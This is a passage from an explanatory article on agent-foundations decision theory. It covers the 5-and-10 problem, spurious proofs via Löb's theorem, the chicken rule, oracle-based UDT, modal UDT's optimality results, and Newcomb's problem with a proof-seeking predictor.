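5. PA ⊢ A() = 5 → X, from lines 2, 3 and 4.
6. PA ⊢ □X → X, from lines 1 and 5.
7. PA ⊢ X, by Löb's theorem.

The agent finds a proof of X and takes $5. If the agent searches only for proofs up to a certain length, the argument needs the bounded version of Löb's theorem, which provides a short enough proof once the limit is large enough. If the limit is too small, the agent finds no such proof and takes $10, so a longer search gives it a worse result.

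The agent also finds the theorem that gives the true payoffs, with x equal to 5 and y equal to 10, but ignores it because it is searching only for a reason to take $5.

The result can be explained more simply. U() returns whatever A() returns, so PA proves that X is equivalent to A() = 5. The agent's rule therefore amounts to "take $5 if it is provable that I take $5". This has the form p ↔ □p, like Henkin's sentence and FairBot's match against itself, and its only solution is that the agent takes $5. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* concludes that a proof that you will do something is not a good reason to do it.

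### Why a sound theory does not prevent this

The agent's beliefs are consistent, even though PA proves both A() = 10 → U() = 0 and A() = 10 → U() = 10. Together these imply that the agent does not take $10, which is true, as is every other theorem in the argument. *Embedded Agency* adds that the error is stable, since further thought will not lead the agent to correct it. More proofs would only give it more true sentences, all compatible with taking $5.

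As with FairBot, PA derives □X → X from the agent's source code and does not need to trust its own proofs.

The problem is that line 4 treats "if I take $10, I get $0" as a material conditional. As a counterfactual, the sentence is false, because an agent that took $10 would get $10. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) rejects the material reading of statements about interventions for the same reason, since it makes them true whenever nobody carries out the intervention. The paper also points out that, for any two sentences p and q, at least one of the material conditionals p → q and q → p is true. But an ordinary claim about what an intervention would do and its converse can both be false.

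A comment beneath *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* attributes the whole problem to replacing a counterfactual "if" with a logical one in order to reuse proof-based systems. This seems right, but it does not supply a counterfactual "if" that a program could use.

Material conditionals are enough for an agent that doesn't have to compare actions. Fallenstein considered a *satisficer*, which takes an action once it has proved that doing so achieves a fixed goal, such as a payoff of at least 7. A proof of A() = 5 → U() ≥ 7 can't lead it to take $5, because taking $5 would make this theorem false. The satisficer relies only on a conditional about the action it actually takes, and a conditional whose first part is true can't be vacuously true. But someone has to choose the threshold, and with a threshold of 4 the agent might settle for $5.

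Real agents can rarely prove that an action is the best one available, but they can face the problem too. Fallenstein proposed the *meliorizer*, which has a fallback action and departs from it only if it can prove that another action is better. This is a sensible design for an agent with limited time, but with $10 as the fallback it is the same agent as the one in *Embedded Agency*. It compares two actions and takes only one, so one of its two conditionals is always about an action it doesn't take.

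### The order of the search

The agent in *Embedded Agency* treats the two actions differently, because a proof can lead it to take the $5 but not the $10. An agent that treated them the same way would look for any proof that assigns payoffs to both actions, stop at the first one with unequal payoffs, and take the action with the higher payoff. If this agent checks short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the proof of the true payoffs is very short.

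The Löb argument no longer works as it stands for this agent. Line 1 assumed that a proof of X would make the agent take $5, but the agent may already have found a different proof and taken $10. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* raises this objection to the argument in general. To establish line 1, PA would have to prove that no proof favouring $10 comes first. The post concludes that the argument works only for a strange agent, built to look for one particular arbitrary sentence, and that this agent's failure is not very interesting.

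The objection is correct for the fairer agent, but it doesn't apply to the agent in *Embedded Agency*. Every proof that stops that agent's search leads to $5, so it doesn't matter which comes first. The agent is also looking for any proof that departing from its fallback would earn more, rather than for one arbitrary sentence.

For the fairer agent, the search order affects both which proof the agent uses and which sentences are provable. If it finds the honest proof first, it takes $10 and gets $10. X is then false, so a sound theory doesn't prove it. PA can prove spurious theorems about taking $5, but these come too late to affect the agent's choice. *Decision Theories*, a 2012 post, makes the same point about an agent choosing between $1 and $10, and adds that an agent can never prove a spurious conditional about the action it takes. A spurious proof can therefore lead the agent to the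 worse choice only if the agent finds it before the honest one.

### A program that supplies the proof

Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. When *Decision Theories* suggested that an opponent might deliberately exploit them, Nesov doubted it in the comments. He could not see how anyone could make the agent find a spurious proof before the natural one, unless the agent sabotaged itself by deciding arbitrarily. The post's author admitted that the idea was speculative.

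Slepnev then found a way to do it, and Nesov conceded the point. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev described an agent that receives a proof P from another program, Q, and checks it before acting:

```
def A(P):
    if P is valid and proves, for some a and u,
       "A(Q()) = a → U() = u, and A(Q()) ≠ a → U() ≤ u":
        return a
    # otherwise, solve the problem some other way

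def U():
    return 5 if A(Q()) == 1 else 10
```

The agent accepts a proof only if it is valid, gives the exact payoff of the recommended action, and shows that no other action would have a higher payoff. The proof refers to itself as Q() because it can't contain its own full text.

Let Z be the sentence "A(Q()) = 1 → U() = 5, and A(Q()) ≠ 1 → U() ≤ 5". Q searches through all possible proofs and returns the first proof of Z it finds. If Z is provable, A accepts the proof and returns 1, and U() returns 5. This makes the first half of Z true, and the second half is true because its "if" part is false. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □Z → Z, and by Löb's theorem it proves Z. The agent therefore takes action 1 and gets 5, although action 2 would have yielded 10.

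Q looks only for a proof of Z, so it doesn't have to place its proof ahead of an honest one in a longer list. It also doesn't lie to the agent, since the proof is valid and Z is true. Slepnev concluded that a UDT agent can't rely on just any source of valid mathematical arguments, because such arguments could lead it to arbitrary actions.

A 2010 comment on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* anticipated this for an agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs. Suppose action 1 pays 1000 and action 2 pays 5. A malicious advisor could assign 99% probability to "if I take action 1, I get 1" and to "if I take action 2, I get 5". The agent would then take action 2, and both statements would be true, so checking the advisor's record for false statements would not expose it.

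*Decision Theories* reports another result, by the LessWrong user gRR, in which the malicious code is in the game and the agent's proof search is well behaved.

### Long calculations and short proofs

Slepnev was more troubled that a badly behaved proof search could arise by accident. Suppose U() returns 5 immediately if the agent takes action 1, but performs a long calculation before returning 10 if the agent takes action 2. A non-spurious proof that action 2 yields 10 has to follow the calculation, which might take a million steps. The spurious proof can skip the calculation because it only needs to show that the agent does not take action 2. It is natural to save time by starting with the actions likely to have the shortest proofs, but a search that does so might find the spurious proof first.

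*Embedded Agency* also observes, more generally, that making a universe harder to predict lengthens the honest proof but barely changes the length of the spurious one. If this is right, agents that look for short proofs will do well in toy problems but become less reliable as their worlds become more realistic.

This comparison of lengths does not prove that an ordinary search would go wrong. If a search stops at the first proof favouring either action, the spurious proof must also show that no proof favouring the other action comes earlier. Checking the earlier candidates one by one could take longer than the calculation the spurious proof was supposed to avoid. Slepnev's Q avoids this difficulty because it looks for a proof of only one sentence.

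Slepnev also noted that a spurious proof can lead to the right choice. If the long calculation ends in 0 instead of 10, action 1 is better, but the agent may choose it because of a proof that does not depend on the calculation. Testing the agent on this problem would not reveal the fault.

### The informal version

People often introduce the 5-and-10 problem with a different argument. In LessWrong's reference page *5-and-10*, an agent reasons that because it maximises money, $5 would have to be the larger amount if it took $5, so it should take $5. Yudkowsky (2009) quotes an earlier example from Gary Drescher in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. An agent chooses among numbered actions, each worth its own number, and has worked out that action 7 is worth 7. It then supposes that it takes action 6. Since it always maximises, it infers that action 6 must be worth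 at least 7, although it is worth only 6.

This argument starts from a premise about the agent's good judgement and overstates the value of the worse action. The Löb argument uses only the source code and understates the value of the better action. Demski's definition in *Spurious Counterfactuals* covers only the second kind of error, since it is limited to "spuriously low evaluations" that are provable because they fulfil themselves.

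The informal argument is easier to resist than the formal one. A commenter on *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* replied that people show by their actions whether they maximise money, so a person who took $5 would learn that they were not a maximiser. *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* gives the example of a professor who imagines slashing his own tyres. Because he trusts his judgement, he infers that he must have had an excellent reason, perhaps a need for an excuse to miss an event. This tells him only the circumstances in which he would do it, not whether it would be a good idea now. Neither reply affects the formal argument, in which the agent never assumes that it chooses well.

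*5-and-10* gives a third version, in which the agent proves it will never take $5, infers that taking $5 would bring an arbitrarily large payoff, and therefore takes $5. This can't happen to an agent whose theory is sound, because the theorem that it never takes $5 would be false.

### Stopping the agent from reasoning about itself

The problem starts when the agent reasons about its own choice, but forbidding this doesn't solve it. *Decision Theories* considers an agent that may not use any statement of the form "my output is a" as a step in a proof. The same fact can still be expressed as a seemingly unrelated statement about numbers that encodes the agent's own reasoning, and no program can recognise every such statement.

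*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* takes a cleaner approach, which is to replace the agent. To evaluate taking $10, it substitutes a program that simply returns 10, and U() then returns 10. With a program that returns 5, U() returns 5. These calculations are about programs with fixed outputs, so the argument from Löb's theorem does not apply, and the agent takes $10.

The substitution works here because U() depends on the agent only through a visible call to A(). But the universe might contain a second program, written differently, that provably returns the same output as A(). Slepnev's agent can discover this and take it into account, whereas replacing only the visible calls would leave the second program unchanged. The predictor in Newcomb's problem may be such a program. A commenter on *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* therefore described the proposal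 as essentially causal decision theory, which might fail on the problems that proof-based UDT was meant to solve. According to the post itself, its agent would defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that cooperates only if its cooperation makes the other player cooperate.

People reason about themselves and still take the $10. *Embedded Agency* suggests this may be partly because their strange conclusions are harmless. Someone who knows they will take the $10 might think "I'd have to be blind to take the $5". This prediction about the alternative is absurd, but it doesn't change their choice. The formal agent can hold an equally absurd belief about the $10, and this belief keeps it from taking the $10.

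### Adding uncertainty

No real agent can be certain what it will do, since its hardware might fail. But *Embedded Agency* offers two reasons to doubt that the problem would disappear if the agent gave every action at least a small probability. First, an agent that is 95% sure it is in a 5-and-10 problem can often go through the same spurious reasoning within that 95%. Second, even if uncertainty lets the agent answer "what if I took the other action?", the answer may not be sensible.

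Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Going right would then be evidence of damage, which would have many other bad effects, so the agent expects going right to turn out badly. If it always goes left for this reason, it has learned nothing about the path on the right. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the same failure in agents that use probabilities instead of proofs.

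Uncertainty helps more if the agent sometimes takes the other action and sees what happens, provided that it can't predict when it will do so. *Embedded Agency* suggests having the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure which one it will take. The chicken rule applies the same idea to proofs.

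## The chicken rule: acting against any proof about one's own action

In the 5-and-10 problem, the spurious theorem about the $10 depends on a proof that the agent does not take the $10. In April 2011 Nesov thought of a rule that prevents a sound theory from containing such a proof: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". If the agent can prove that it won't take an action, it takes that action. People call this "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses.

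### The agent with an oracle

In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev combined the rule with a halting oracle. The agent uses the oracle only to ask whether a sentence has a proof in some theory S, such as PA. In outline:

```
def A():
    for a in actions:
        if provable("A() ≠ a"):
            return a                  # the chicken rule
    for a in actions:
        find a u with provable("A() = a → U() = u")
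        if there is none: break down
    return the a with the highest u
```

Two lemmas show that this agent takes only box 2 in Newcomb's problem if S is sound.

*Lemma 1. S proves A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000 and A() = 2 → U() = 1,000.* Both follow from the source code of U(), whatever A() is.

*Lemma 2. S proves no other payoff for either action.* Suppose S proved A() = 1 → U() = 42. With Lemma 1, this would give a proof of A() ≠ 1. In its first loop, the agent would then find an action that it provably doesn't take, and would take it. S would have proved a false sentence, which a sound theory never does. The same argument works for action 2.

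The agent therefore gets past the first loop, finds the payoffs 1,000,000 and 1,000 and no others, and returns 1.

Slepnev first wrote that a proof of A() ≠ 1 would make S inconsistent, but a reader pointed out that it would only make S unsound. The difference affects what the agent does. Let S be PA with the false axiom □⊥, which is consistent but unsound. S proves that S is inconsistent, so it proves that S proves everything, including A() ≠ 1. It therefore proves that the agent's first check succeeds and the agent returns 1, and hence that A() ≠ 2. Because S is consistent and proves A() = 1, it does not prove A() ≠ 1. The agent's first check therefore fails, its second check finds the proof of A() ≠ 2, and it takes both boxes for $1,000.

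### What the rule changes

The chain of worlds shows how the rule works when S is PA. The oracle is no obstacle to using the chain. As *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains, PA can also express what a program with an oracle returns, so the agent's definition still becomes a modalized formula. If the agent checks action 1 before action 2, Newcomb's problem gives this table:

| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
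|---|---|---|---|---|
| □(A() ≠ 1) | true | false | false | false |
| □(A() ≠ 2) | true | true | false | false |
| A() | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| U() | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The chicken rule determines the action at worlds 0 and 1, and the agent compares payoffs from world 2 on. At world 1 the agent takes both boxes and gets 1,000, so "A() = 2 → U() = 0" is false there and PA doesn't prove it. If the agent took one box at every world, the conditional would be true everywhere and PA would prove it.

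The same holds in general. PA proves exactly the sentences that are true in all its models, the structures that satisfy its axioms. Since PA does not prove A() ≠ a for any action a, each action has a model in which the agent takes it, and any provable payoff for that action must be correct there. These models are strange, because the agent takes both boxes only in models where PA+1 is inconsistent, and their strangeness causes trouble in some other problems.

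PA can't prove that the agent takes only box 2 either, because such a proof would also show that it doesn't take both. One commenter concluded that Slepnev's own proof must use an unsound system, since the proof establishes A() = 1 and therefore A() ≠ 2. The reply is that Slepnev reasons about S from outside, in a stronger theory such as standard set theory, while the agent reacts only to proofs in S.

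### What the agent gains and what it costs

In a deterministic universe only one action ever happens, so it is hard to say what makes it better than the others. The oracle agent gives "better" a definite meaning by comparing the payoffs that S proves. By the argument of Lemma 2, a sound S never proves two different payoffs for the same action. If S proves a payoff for each action, the best action relative to S is the one with the highest provable payoff, and the agent always takes it.

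No computer has a halting oracle. An oracle for ordinary programs also can't answer every question about programs that call it, so it may seem paradoxical for the agent to ask the oracle about itself. Slepnev replied that the agent only asks whether a search for a certain proof would halt, and that search is an ordinary program, even if the proof is about a program with an oracle. For Newcomb's problem, S only needs to assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

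The agent also fails if some action has no provable payoff. Slepnev called universes where this happens unfair, comparing them to a universe that rewards agents for running a particular algorithm rather than for what they do. But he had no strong argument that the agent succeeds in exactly the problems people would consider fair. A reader suggested counting an unknown payoff as 0. Slepnev agreed that such an agent would work but was reluctant to call it optimal, since the action valued at 0 might be the best one.

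The agent can break down even in a game that looks fair. Against an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it does well. S proves that both players make the same move, so cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, and both cooperate. In 2013 a LessWrong user showed that this depends on something that looks like a mere detail, the order in which the agents check their actions. Let player 1 check D before C, and let player 2 be the same program except that it checks C before D:

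| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | D | C | D | breaks down |
| Player 2 | C | D | D | breaks down |
| Player 1's payoff | 3 | 0 | 1 | none |

At world 0 everything is provable, so each player takes the action it checks first. Player 1 defects at worlds 0 and 2 but gets a payoff of 3 at one and 1 at the other, so no single payoff for defecting is provable. The same is true of player 2, so both players break down. Slepnev had claimed success only for identical agents and said the rest of the multiplayer problem was unsolved.

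### Doing without the oracle

According to a comment beneath *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, versions with a time limit came first, and Slepnev and Nesov turned to an oracle mainly to avoid an arbitrary limit. The rule can achieve less without an oracle, because an agent that runs on a computer eventually halts, and a record of its run amounts to a proof of what it does. No rule can prevent this proof from existing, so the aim is to keep the agent from finding it before acting.

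Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, worked out how far the agent has to search. Suppose the agent considers proofs in order of length, and the genuine conditionals have proofs of at most L characters. If a spurious conditional about action a also had a proof of at most L characters, it would combine with the genuine one to give a proof of A() ≠ a only slightly longer than 2L. So the agent first searches all proofs up to this length, and if one of them shows that it won't take some action, it takes that action. If S is sound, the agent finds no such proof. This means no spurious conditional has a proof of L characters or fewer, and the agent decides using the genuine ones.

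To set the limit, the programmer has to know L. A commenter noticed that this may be circular, because raising the limit changes the agent's source code, which may make the honest proofs longer. Nesov agreed that this could happen, in which case the programmer needs a value of L that still holds after the change. The difficulty does not arise in Newcomb's problem, because the honest proofs there don't use the agent's source code.

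A LessWrong user who rediscovered the rule in 2023 gave a version that doesn't require L in advance. For each action, the agent goes through proofs in order of length until it finds a payoff. If it finds a proof that it won't take the action before it finds a payoff, it takes the action. So if it does find a payoff, any proof of A() ≠ a must be longer than the proof of that payoff, and the agent can't have reached the payoff by proving A() ≠ a. This guarantee is weaker than Nesov's because a spurious conditional might have a short proof of some other kind while the proof of the genuine one is very long, as in Slepnev's example of a universe that performs a long calculation. The agent can reduce this risk by continuing to look for proofs of A() ≠ a after it has found a payoff.

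### Is the threat reasonable?

The rule can commit the agent to absurd actions. If one of the options is to jump off a bridge, the agent will jump as soon as it proves that it won't. The usual defence is that a sound theory contains no such proof, so the rule never makes the agent jump. Commenters on Slepnev's post worked out that, with two actions, the agent takes the first one it checks because of the rule only if S is inconsistent. They also found that it takes the second because of the rule only if adding the axiom that S is consistent makes S inconsistent. These two cases are worlds 0 and 1 in the table for Newcomb's problem.

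Hardly anyone worries about either case for PA. The defence is weaker for an agent whose theory also contains beliefs about the physical world, some of which may be false. If those beliefs make the theory inconsistent, the agent takes the first action on its list, whatever the payoff. It would be sensible to put something harmless first and leave out the terrible options. The 2023 post's light-hearted version of the rule for people also advised readers to decide which options are acceptable before they start.

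A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* proposed that the agent ignore an action it provably won't take, which might seem safer than taking it. Nesov replied that the agent would then be a fatalist, asking what it will do under the laws of nature instead of what it should do. In the 5-and-10 problem, such an agent's choice depends on its default action and not on the payoffs. At world 0 the agent provably takes neither amount, so it ignores both and falls back on the default. If the default is to take the $5, then at world 1 it is provable that the agent doesn't take the $10, so it ignores the $10 and takes the $5 again. The same happens at every later world.

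An agent could also do without the rule by looking for theorems of the form A() = a → U() ≥ u, for any number u. It takes the action with the highest provable u, or returns an error if there is no highest. If it is provable that this agent returns an error, then it provably takes no action, so every such conditional is provable, there is no highest u, and the agent returns an error. By Löb's theorem, the agent does return an error.

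### Hidden correlates and hidden choices

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* calls the rule a hack that removes one contradiction without explaining what a counterfactual is. It describes an agent that pictures a number when, and only when, it is about to choose that number. From scans of the agent's brain, one might prove that it will picture a 5 without proving anything about its choice. One could also prove that if it chose 10, it would picture a 10. Supposing that it chooses 10 then leads to a contradiction, so any claim about the payoff of choosing 10 can be proved. The post argues that the rule can't prevent this, because the agent never proves anything about its own action. The same problem arises if a perfect predictor replaces the mental picture.

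This objection overlooks how little the rule requires. If S proves that the agent pictures only a 5, and that choosing 10 would mean picturing a 10, then S also proves that the agent doesn't choose 10. The oracle agent would find this proof and choose 10, so a sound S can't prove both premises. The objection is stronger against an agent with a limited search, which might find the two premises but stop before it reaches the proof that combines them. The broader complaint is fair, since the rule protects conditionals that S can already prove and gives no account of what would happen where S proves nothing. Nesov at first hoped the rule would provide a general way to construct counterfactual worlds, but soon decided the construction was less interesting than it had seemed.

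Another drawback of the rule is that it prevents other programs that use the same theory from proving what the agent will choose. If an agent applies the chicken rule to proofs in PA, PA can't prove that the agent cooperates, so FairBot defects against it. Nesov points out that the rule blocks proofs only of unconditional facts, such as "player 1 cooperates". The conditional "if player 1 cooperates, player 2 cooperates" can still be provable, and two agents that follow the rule can cooperate on the basis of such conditionals. FairBot can't, because it searches for a proof of the unconditional fact.

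Nesov also suggested applying the rule to another program's action. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has much less computing power than the agent. The agent can simulate the predictor, learn what is in the boxes and take both, so the predictor does best to leave box 2 empty. Suppose instead that the predictor fills box 2 only if it proves the agent will take just that box, and that the agent takes both boxes if it proves, within a short time limit, that the predictor will fill box 2. If both reason soundly, the agent can't find this proof, because taking both boxes would make the predictor's proof wrong. This might keep the agent simple enough for the predictor to analyse. Nesov left open whether the two programs then reach the good outcome. Wei Dai asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to make unpredictable to itself, and Nesov had no complete answer.

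### When playing chicken is the only way to win

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) examines agents that have an oracle but no chicken rule. Each action has a true payoff that depends only on the action, and PA proves that if the agent takes the action, it gets that payoff. For each action, the agent uses the oracle to check the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves the action yields. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff, breaking ties in favour of the action later in its list.

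With the oracle, the agent finds a proof whenever one exists. PA can therefore prove which payoff the agent would record if a certain sentence were provable, and this kind of self-knowledge leads to spurious proofs.

For each action, the agent records either the true payoff or the first payoff it asks about. If it records a false payoff, PA proves two different payoffs for the action, and so proves that the agent doesn't take it. PA then proves every payoff for that action, including the first one the agent asks about, so the agent records that one.

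Suppose the agent first looks for proofs that taking $5 yields 5 and that taking $10 yields 0. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take the $10, the agent records 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and takes the $5. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem, as in the 5-and-10 problem, the agent does take the $5.

Benson-Tilsen's theorem gives the agent's choice for any number of actions. One action *dominates* another if its true payoff and its first payoff (the one the agent asks about first) are both higher than the other action's first payoff, with ties going to the later action. In each pair of actions, the one with the higher true payoff wins unless the other dominates it. Exactly one action wins against all the others, and the agent takes it. In the example, the $5 dominates the $10 because its true and first payoffs are both 5, while the first payoff for the $10 is 0.

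A programmer may know the possible payoffs but not which action leads to which. According to the paper's corollary, the only search order that always leads to the best action in this case starts every search with the highest possible payoff, or with an invented value above all the others if there is no highest. An action that the agent provably doesn't take then looks as good as any action could, which gives the agent a reason to take it. This has the same effect as the chicken rule. If the search for some action starts lower, another action may dominate it, and the agent may choose that other action even though its true payoff is lower.

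The proof of the corollary assumes that the losing action's payoff could always be higher. With finitely many payoffs, there is a small exception. The last action in the list can safely start with the second-highest payoff, because only an action that really yields the highest payoff could then dominate it.

Benson-Tilsen titles the section containing these results "Playing chicken is the only way to win", but the results cover only agents that search in this way, and only the choice of search order. They do not rule out an agent that evaluates its actions by something other than provable material conditionals. Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and because an agent able to rewrite its code might delete the rule. Benson-Tilsen offers the results as some small evidence that agents which know every logical consequence of their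 beliefs can't avoid such sabotage. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes an agent that gets the same protection without the explicit rule, by searching for proofs of the best outcomes first.

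## Modal updateless decision theory: what it guarantees and what it does not

Modal updateless decision theory (modal UDT) does without the chicken rule by having the agent look for the best outcome first and take an action that provably leads to it. Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2017), set it out in provability logic in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. One can then use the chain of worlds to work out what the agent does in a given problem, and prove theorems about how well it does in general.

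### Searching from the best outcome down

In outline:

```
def A():
    for u in outcomes:            # from best to worst
        for a in actions:         # in a fixed order
            if provable("A() = a → U() = u"):
                return a
    return default
```

In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent first checks whether either action provably yields 10. It can prove A() = 10 → U() = 10 from the source code of U(), so it takes the $10 and never checks whether doing so yields 0.

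As with Slepnev's 2010 agent, if the theory is sound, this agent gets the outcome it proved would follow from its action, because taking the action makes the "if" part of the conditional true. Spurious proofs also can't make it settle for an outcome worse than one it can provably reach. If some action provably leads to u, the search stops at that pair or at an earlier one, whose outcome is at least as good.

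Slepnev's oracle agent needed the chicken rule because it looked up only one payoff for each action, and that payoff might have been spurious, as Fallenstein pointed out in the comments on Slepnev's post. Abram Demski noted there that the new agent still plays chicken implicitly, as Benson-Tilsen's agents do when they check the highest payoff first.

Spurious proofs can still exist, but only when they do no harm. Suppose the agent in the 5-and-10 problem checks the $10 before the $5. PA can verify that the agent's first test succeeds, so PA proves that the agent takes the $10. PA therefore also proves "if I take the $5, I get $10". Fallenstein concluded that either the agent gets the best possible outcome or it finds no spurious conditionals.

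Like Slepnev's 2010 agent, modal UDT doesn't need to be told where it is in the universe, since the provable conditionals cover any other program that provably returns the same output. Slepnev called the relation between action and outcome "logical causality". Demski thought this name was too broad, since the method evaluates only the agent's own actions and can't be used to answer questions such as "what if π were 3?"

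### Decision problems as formulas

A universe program can run the agent, but the agent can't run the universe, because the universe would then run the agent again. *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains that this difference carries over to the formulas, so the universe's formulas can mention the agent's action anywhere, while the agent's can mention outcomes only inside boxes.

With two actions and two outcomes, let a stand for "the agent takes action 1" and g for "the outcome is good". If action 2 is the default, modal UDT is the definition

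a ↔ □(a → g) ∨ (□(a → ¬g) ∧ ¬□(¬a → g))

The agent takes action 1 if that provably leads to the good outcome, or if it provably leads to the bad outcome and action 2 doesn't provably lead to the good one. Otherwise it takes action 2. A formula for g, the statement that the outcome is good, describes the universe. Suppose the outcome is good exactly when the agent takes action 2, so that g ↔ ¬a, where a means that the agent takes action 1. The agent's definition then reduces to a ↔ □¬a, whose solution is □⊥. This is false, so the agent takes action 2 and gets the good outcome.

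Fallenstein generalised this to any number of actions and outcomes. A *decision problem* is a list of formulas, one for each outcome, that define when the outcome occurs in terms of the agent's action. A *decision theory* is a list of formulas, one for each action, that define when the agent takes it in terms of what is provable about the outcomes. GL must prove that exactly one formula in each list is true. Substituting the problem's formulas into the theory's formulas puts every mention of the action inside a box. The fixed point theorem therefore implies that every decision theory has exactly one result in every decision problem.

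A problem is *extensional* if its outcome depends only on the action taken, and not on how the agent chose it. It is *provably extensional* if GL proves this:

(a⃗ ↔ b⃗) → (P(a⃗) ↔ P(b⃗))

Here a⃗ and b⃗ are the actions of two agents, and P gives the outcome. The formula means that two agents who take the same action get the same outcome. If the action appears only outside boxes in the problem, the formula is a tautology. In Slepnev's original version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor simply runs A(), so the problem is provably extensional.

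A problem might not be extensional if the agent's action appears inside a box. For example, a problem that rewards provably taking action 1 rewards an agent that always takes action 1 but not one that takes it exactly when PA is consistent, although both in fact take it.

### Every theory fails some extensional problem

No decision theory does as well as possible in every extensional problem. A LessWrong user, drnickbone, argued this informally, and Fallenstein turned the argument into a proof.

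Every modal decision theory T with at least two actions and two outcomes has an "evil" problem. This problem gives the second-best outcome to an agent that does what T would do in it, and the best outcome to an agent that does anything else. Although the definition refers to T's action in the same problem, that action is easy to work out. When T itself faces the problem, its action always matches, so it always gets the second-best outcome. T therefore acts as it would in a universe that returned the second-best outcome whatever it did. This gives a formula B for T's action that contains no sentence letters.

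The evil problem compares the agent's action with B. The agent's action appears only outside boxes, so the problem is provably extensional. T gets the second-best outcome, while an agent that always takes some other action gets the best.

The evil problem for modal UDT shows how narrow the failure is. Suppose there are two actions and two outcomes, and the agent checks action 1 first. The table shows two versions of modal UDT facing the evil problem for the version that uses PA:

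| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action of modal UDT using PA | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Action of modal UDT using PA+1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Provability in PA+1 follows the same rule as provability in PA, except that world 0 is excluded. The version that uses PA takes action 1 and gets the second-best outcome, while the version that uses PA+1 takes action 2 and gets the best. However, the PA+1 version fails an evil problem of its own.

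One commenter doubted that the agents who beat T are any wiser than T. The commenter thought that an evil problem contains a question slightly too hard for T, that the other agents do better only because they know the answer, and that T would do equally well if given the answer.

### The optimality theorem

Fallenstein's theorem makes this reply precise:

*For every provably extensional decision problem, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT, if it searches for proofs in PA with the extra axiom φ, gets the best outcome that any agent can get in that problem.*

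The proof has five steps:

1. For each action i, let f(i) be the outcome for an agent that always takes i. Let φ be the sentence that lists all these outcomes. It is true and contains no letters.
2. GL proves that an agent who takes action i gets the same outcome as the agent that always takes i, because the problem is provably extensional.
3. PA with φ therefore proves A() = i → U() = f(i) for every action i.
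4. By step 2, any agent gets f(i) for the action i that it takes, so no agent can do better than the best of these outcomes.
5. By step 3, modal UDT stops when it reaches that best outcome, if it hasn't stopped earlier. PA with φ is sound, so the agent gets the outcome at which it stops. This can't be worse than the best f(i), and by step 4 it can't be better.

This result is weak by itself, because φ lists what each action leads to, and an agent that has this list as an axiom can be expected to choose well. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* reports a much better version by Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff. Since φ is true and contains no letters, it holds from some world n upwards, and PA+n proves it. Modal UDT therefore needs no special axioms about the problem, only a strong enough consistency axiom. Any larger n also works, so for any finite collection of provably extensional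 problems a single n is enough. According to the comments, the result also holds for agents that use the chicken rule.

No single n is enough for all extensional problems, because for every n there is an evil problem that requires a theory stronger than PA+n. The programmer has to choose n in advance, and the theorem doesn't specify how large it must be for a problem they haven't seen.

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* also compares modal UDT with other decision theories. Suppose the agent's theory is sound and can prove which action a rival takes in a provably extensional problem, and which outcome the rival gets. The agent can then use extensionality to prove that it would get the same outcome by taking the same action. It either takes that action or stops its search earlier at an outcome at least as good. The agent can therefore do at least as well as the rival without knowing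 what every other action would lead to.

### Newcomb's problem with a predictor that needs a proof

The theorem no longer applies if the predictor in Newcomb's problem looks for a proof instead of running the agent. Suppose it fills box 2 if and only if PA proves that the agent takes only box 2. In code:

```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if provable("A() = 1") else 0
    if A() == 1:
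        return box2
    return box1 + box2
```

The possible payoffs, from best to worst, are 1,001,000, 1,000,000, 1,000 and 0. An agent that always takes only box 2 gets 1,000,000, because PA can easily prove what it does. Modal UDT, using PA and checking action 1 (take box 2 only) before action 2 (take both), does this:

| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 2 | full | full | empty | empty | empty |
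| A() | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | default |
| U() | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 or 1,000 |

The table is easy to check by hand:

- **World 0.** Everything is provable. Box 2 is full, and the agent acts on the first conditional it tests, A() = 1 → U() = 1,001,000.
- **World 1.** That conditional was false at world 0. But A() = 2 → U() = 1,001,000 was true there, because the agent didn't take both boxes. The agent now takes both. Box 2 is still full, since the agent took only box 2 at world 0.
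- **World 2.** The agent took both boxes at world 1, so "A() = 1" is no longer provable and box 2 is empty from here on. The agent did get 1,001,000 at world 1, so it takes both boxes again, but this time it gets only 1,000.
- **World 3.** Neither action provably yields 1,001,000 any more. The agent has taken only box 2 once, at world 0, and got 1,000,000. It therefore takes only box 2 and finds it empty.
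- **World 4.** Taking only box 2 has led to 1,000,000 at one world and 0 at another, and taking both boxes has led to 1,001,000 and 1,000. No single payoff is provable for either action, so the agent falls back on its default, here and at every higher world.

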